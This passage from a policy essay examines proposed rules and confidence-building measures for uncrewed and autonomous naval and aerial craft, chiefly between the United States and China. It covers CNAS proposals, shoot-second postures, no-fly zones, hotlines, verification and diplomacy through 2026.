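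Their other model is prize law, which began in the 12th century. It set out which ships captains could attack in wartime, how ships had to mark themselves, what cargo captains could seize and how they had to treat the crew. Captains spent long periods out of contact, so governments agreed on the rules beforehand. An autonomous vessel is in a similar position, except that a captain could use his judgement when the rules didn't fit.

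Ideally, a state would harm itself by breaking the rules. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the rule that armies must accept surrender. An army that ignores it will face enemies who fight to the death because they have no reason to surrender. Right-of-way rules at sea partly work this way, since a ship that turns the wrong way may wreck itself, but most rules about force do not.

*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), by Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on what happens after an accident. Kahn expects accidents sooner or later, and she wants a procedure that settles responsibility and gives both governments a way to back down. For example, a navy whose vessel had rammed another might have to say within a day whether it had intended the collision. It would have to admit to either an attack or unsafe software, but the other government would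 have a statement to hold it to.

Kahn argued in 2023 that the time was right for an agreement because military AI was good enough to use but its final form was still undecided. Her case for acting soon is stronger now that the US Navy has hundreds of small uncrewed boats. But the negotiators of 1972 could draw on years of collisions and near misses, and navies with little experience of autonomous craft may not yet know which rules they need.

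### Shugart's three routes

Shugart sets out three ways for the United States to proceed.

| Route | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | Washington applies CUES and its 2014 and 2015 memoranda with China to uncrewed craft | Nobody, though allies could join |
| Small amendments | The two governments extend the existing texts to uncrewed craft | China |
| Fuller agreement | They negotiate new rules written for uncrewed craft | China |

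CNAS recommends taking these steps in order. It proposes that other countries that use CUES make matching declarations, and names nine candidates, including Japan, the Philippines and Indonesia. The United States would reserve the right to suspend its declaration at any time.

Publishing one side's rules helps even if the other side keeps its own secret. If Washington announced how its vessels pass others, Chinese engineers could test their software against that behaviour. A unilateral declaration may still look like a concession to China, because American commanders would restrain themselves around Chinese drones and get no promise in return. Breaking Defense compares the idea to careful driving. A reckless driver may still hit a careful one, but the careful driver will have fewer accidents than if he drove recklessly too.

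Shugart concedes that Beijing might become more suspicious if Washington moved first. CNAS sees an advantage in moving first, because whoever frames a problem early tends to set the terms of the debate, and supporters can later label holdouts as rogues. This is a reasonable way to recruit allies, but it is unlikely to reassure China.

The small amendments would mainly change definitions, as Britain and Russia did in 2021 when they agreed to delete the word "manned". Both governments would also promise to follow existing international guidance as far as practicable until the international bodies update it.

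The fuller agreement in CNAS's list would contain:

- working radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed craft, where feasible
- a promise not to blind their navigation sensors or disrupt their control links
- a duty to fly uncrewed aircraft in a way that minimises hazards to others
- a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft
- a right for either side to exempt uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, for as long as it needs to.

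### Firing only second

Under a "shoot-second posture", autonomous craft fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state adopted this rule and every craft applied it correctly, nobody would shoot. In Deeks's scenario, State B's vehicles followed the rule, but State A's broke it by firing in response to noise.

Sensors make mistakes, however. Suppose a craft has one chance in 1,000, in each encounter, of mistaking something harmless for an attack. If two such craft meet 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of them fires by mistake is

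1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

The other craft could then legitimately shoot back. A navy could reduce the risk by programming its craft to return fire only after being hit, which it could hardly ask of a crew.

A rival could also exploit this rule without firing. Jamming and attaching a tow line don't count as gunfire, so a boat's crew who trusted the announcement could tow the vessel away, as Iran tried to do in 2022. A navy that adopts the rule must either accept that it may lose some craft or send crewed ships to protect them.

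The main temptation to break the rule comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose a fight costs a state F if it strikes first and a larger amount, S, if its rival does, while peace costs nothing. If p is the chance that the rival is about to strike, waiting is the better choice as long as

p × S < F, which means p < F/S

If S is twice F, the state should wait unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If S is five times F, it should wait only while the chance of an attack is below 20 percent. When the encounter involves a single surveillance drone in peacetime, p is tiny and the rule is easy to keep. In a confrontation between missile-armed fleets, both p and S rise, so the rule is hardest to keep when a mistake would do the most damage.

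### Closing areas to drones

Horowitz and Scharre suggest keeping autonomous craft out of places where a surprise would be especially dangerous, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and waters that two states both claim. They also mention other countries' exclusive economic zones. A ban there would set the same rule for China and the United States but restrict the United States far more, because American surveillance craft operate near China much more often than Chinese craft do near the United States. Accepting it would also come close to conceding China's view that foreign military surveillance in its zone needs consent.

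States most need a buffer where they disagree about ownership, but a state that withdraws its drones may appear to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such closed areas to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart. Elsewhere, a disclaimer might help. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provides that nothing done under it strengthens or weakens any country's claim, and a drone agreement could say the same. But this may reassure governments around the South China Sea less, because the sea matters much more to them than Antarctica did to its claimants in 1959.

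In Shugart's version, the two sides would agree in advance on types of area where uncrewed craft must be unarmed, but one or both armed forces would announce the actual locations only during a crisis. The weakness is that if one side announced such an area in the middle of a confrontation, the other might suspect it of trying to move armed drones out of the way before an attack.

North and South Korea have tried permanent zones on land. Their military agreement of September 2018 closed the airspace on both sides of the line that divides them. From that November, drones had to stay at least 10 kilometres from the line in the west and 15 in the east, while crewed aeroplanes had to stay 20 kilometres away in the west and 40 in the east. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would take six minutes to cross the western strip, which left a little time to identify it. The limits applied regardless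 of how an aircraft was controlled, so neither side needed to know about the other's software.

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones crossed the line, and one reached the edge of the restricted airspace around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any of them down and sent their own drones north in response. Both governments had broken the rule, but neither ended the agreement over it.

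The agreement collapsed after North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit in November 2023. South Korea responded by suspending the no-fly clause so that it could resume aerial surveillance near the line, and the next day North Korea renounced the whole agreement. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, and that October North Korea accused it of flying drones over Pyongyang. In August 2025, South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement step by step.

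The Korean zones had clear limits that radar could check, at least for larger aircraft. But South Korea relied more on aerial surveillance than North Korea did, so it had more to gain from leaving the agreement. CNAS's exemption clause could create a similar problem to the one in Korea, where suspending one part of the agreement gave the other side a reason to abandon all of it.

### Notice and hotlines

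States could agree to tell each other in advance how many uncrewed vessels they will operate in an area, and on which dates. European states, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in Stockholm in 1986, when they promised to announce large army exercises 42 days ahead. But small vessels are easier to hide than tank divisions, so a navy could announce three and send five, and it would most want to leave out any that were spying.

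The agreement could deal with this by protecting only announced craft. A navy that kept a vessel secret would then risk a rival seizing it, as China seized the American glider in 2016. Navies would still hide their most sensitive craft, but they would have a reason to announce the ordinary ones.

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the first hotline between their leaders in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Horowitz and Scharre want a hotline between armed forces, so that one side can ask why a craft is behaving strangely and the other can explain. Officers can do this in private, without having to look tough for an audience at home. A call couldn't stop two craft that exchange fire within seconds, but it could affect what the governments do in the following hour if the officer who answers knows how the craft works.

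A government can break a hotline agreement by not answering a call. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, an uncrewed aircraft, off South Carolina. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers that day, and Beijing declined. Shugart thinks Chinese officials see military contact as a reward for better American behaviour, whereas Washington values it most when relations are bad. If he is right, another telephone line won't help much, because the two governments disagree about when to use it.

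### Nuclear weapons

Most states would give up little by agreeing to ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no nuclear power deployed uncrewed submarines, fighters or bombers with such weapons. The general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop". The exception is Russia, which has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't affect Poseidon.

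The ban would also make ordinary encounters safer. A captain who trusted the ban could seize an uncrewed submarine without worrying that its owner would mistake the seizure for an attack on its nuclear forces. But a state that feared losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack might secretly put a few warheads on uncrewed submarines. CNAS accepts that rivals couldn't readily check whether it had done so. One expert it interviewed added that the Pentagon's own policy is not to discuss which ships and aircraft carry nuclear weapons. The ban, which would be the only rule neither side could suspend, would therefore depend almost entirely on trust.

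### Testing against the other side's systems

Deeks wants states to test their craft against an adversarial system, and they can do some of this testing without their rival's help. For example, Ukrainian investigators read the code in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, and engineers could use such code to build a simulated opponent.

A joint trial would be more realistic. Two navies could each send a vessel through an agreed set of crossings and compare the tracks afterwards. Either navy might bring software that behaved better than the version it used at sea. It would have a strong reason to do so in a test of how close a boat may come before the vessel reacts, but little to gain in a test of right-of-way rules, because its own vessel could later be in a collision that an honest test would have prevented.

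Horowitz and Scharre propose easier steps. Armed forces could publish how they test their systems but not the results. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other states to carry them out but keeps its own confidential. States could also agree on common testing standards, or let civilian scientists work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet engineers worked together on the Apollo-Soyuz space flight of 1975.

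All these steps have a drawback if they succeed, because a rival that learns to test better will also field better weapons. During a tense peacetime patrol, a drone that fails unpredictably is probably more dangerous to a rival navy than one that works, but in a war that navy might well prefer its enemy's drones to fail.

### What a rival can check

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several ways to verify limits on military AI. States could allow intrusive inspections, restrict computing infrastructure, or regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight, payload and behaviour. Inspections work poorly for software, because a state could easily change it back afterwards. Restricting computers would also be difficult, because a commercial minicomputer was enough to guide the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Payload limits are more promising, because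 a vessel with no room for a missile can't launch one, whatever software it runs.

In the 2024 study, CNAS recommends concentrating on what a rival can see or measure for itself.

| Potentially checkable | Not readily checkable |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and height of craft that sensors can detect | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Whether craft follow agreed rules in everyday encounters | Rules of engagement in an emergency |
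| Lights and markings | Which state owns a craft, or whether a company runs it for a state |
| Broadcasts, by comparing them with other sensor data | How many craft are in an area |
| Whether some types of craft carry weapons, and which | Whether a craft carries nuclear weapons |
| | How a state will react to losing a craft |

If an agreement covers something in the right-hand column, each side may suspect the other of cheating even when neither is. For example, if a rule barred only "autonomous" craft from an area, the owner of any drone there could claim that a person was steering it. A rule barring all uncrewed craft, like the Korean one, would avoid that argument.

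Even the left-hand column covers habits better than single events. Suppose radar detects a small drone on 30 percent of its flights into a closed area. The drone will probably get away with one flight. If it makes ten, the chance that radar detects it at least once is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

A state can therefore find out whether its rival routinely respects the area, but it can't be sure of detecting the one flight that comes before an attack.

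China's wariness of verification is another obstacle. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side, and some believe the United States misused it to gain an opening into Soviet society. Beijing usually wants trust to be established before verification, whereas Western governments tend to see verification as a way to build trust. Beijing also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. Rules about outward behaviour would partly address China's objection to verification, because each navy could check compliance with its own radar instead of sending inspectors to Chinese bases, though the navy with better sensors would still learn more.

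### A simulated crisis in the Spratly Islands

CNAS tried out its proposals at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Founders Pledge, which describes the event in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, had given CNAS $100,000 for the project and advised another fund to give the same amount for the workshop. Attendees included serving and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and people from AI companies.

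Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the exercise, which was set in 2030 during a US-Chinese crisis over the Philippines, as China held live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands. Players split into groups and imagined how the crisis would unfold depending on which confidence-building measures were already in place.

CNAS concluded that one or both governments might abandon the measures in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft would make useful targets. According to Breaking Defense, the participants still thought that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures on their own, even if China refused or cheated.

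The first conclusion is plausible, and the arithmetic of striking first leads to a similar one. But the exercise is weak evidence. Neither Founders Pledge nor Breaking Defense says how many people played or how the groups' results differed, so it isn't clear whether the groups with more measures did any better. Founders Pledge also lists no Chinese officials among the participants, so outsiders were probably guessing at China's moves.

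The exemption clause in CNAS's fuller agreement takes this finding into account by letting a government suspend a rule openly. A government that expects to break a rule in a crisis is more likely to sign if it has this option, and an announcement at least warns the other side's captains that the rule no longer holds. But the rival may take the announcement as a sign that an attack is coming. Requiring 24 hours' notice would make the announcement less alarming, but it would also make the clause less useful to a government that needs to act quickly.

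Agreed limits on force sometimes hold even after fighting starts. India and China had agreed to limit weapons and troops along their disputed Himalayan border, but deadly clashes still broke out there in 2020. CNAS points out that the soldiers fought with fists and clubs rather than firearms, which probably kept the number of deaths down. The soldiers knew the custom and could decide on the spot to follow it, whereas an autonomous craft would follow such a limit only if someone had programmed it in and left it in place when the crisis began.

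### Submarines and the value of ambiguity

Prize law is an encouraging model because it lasted for centuries, but the way it broke down is discouraging. It required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, could be rammed or shelled, and had no room for the other ship's crew. In the First World War, Germany turned to sinking ships without warning. States restated the rules in treaties in the 1930s, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

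Horowitz and Scharre conclude from this that the incentive to break the rules was too strong and that the rules didn't adapt to the new craft. Negotiators can do more about the second problem. A small underwater drone can't answer a voice call or rescue sailors, so an agreement that required either would fail in the same way. A more realistic agreement could require the drone to keep its distance from crewed ships.

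Navies may also prefer not to reveal what their craft will do. A rival that doesn't know how close it can come before an uncrewed vessel reacts may stay well away. If the navy publishes a limit of 500 metres, the rival can safely sit at 510. This is a good argument for keeping some thresholds secret, but not for hiding which way a vessel turns when it meets another head-on.

Horowitz and Scharre warn that a dispute over one detail can derail a long public code of conduct, and that unhappy states may then start rival negotiations, as they have over cyber operations. They also think democracies are more likely than other states to keep the agreements they sign, so a democracy that gave up a weapon would lose more if its rival cheated.

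### Diplomacy in late 2026

The idea of an incidents agreement has had at least one supporter in the Chinese military. Horowitz and Scharre report that in February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel, published an article calling for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. His article isn't government policy. In a position paper of December 2021, Beijing asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. This is a request for restraint in building such systems, and it doesn't cover how they should behave when they meet.

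The regular maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese armed forces are the obvious place to negotiate small amendments. China suspended them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, and the two sides met again in Hawaii in November 2025. Talks that one government suspends to show displeasure are a fragile basis for a new agreement, but they bring together officers who know how encounters at sea go wrong.

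On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November. The channel could grow into something like the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, but only if it reaches the people who command uncrewed craft. An official assigned to discuss a runaway commercial AI model might not know that a naval drone had gone missing.

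Wider diplomacy has produced general principles. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. About a year later, more than 150 representatives from over 50 countries met near Washington to work out how to put it into practice, Breaking Defense reports. A separate series of international conferences on responsible military AI began at the same gathering in The Hague and continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. The signatories included Canada, France and South Korea, which are all on CNAS's list of partners for a joint declaration on uncrewed craft.
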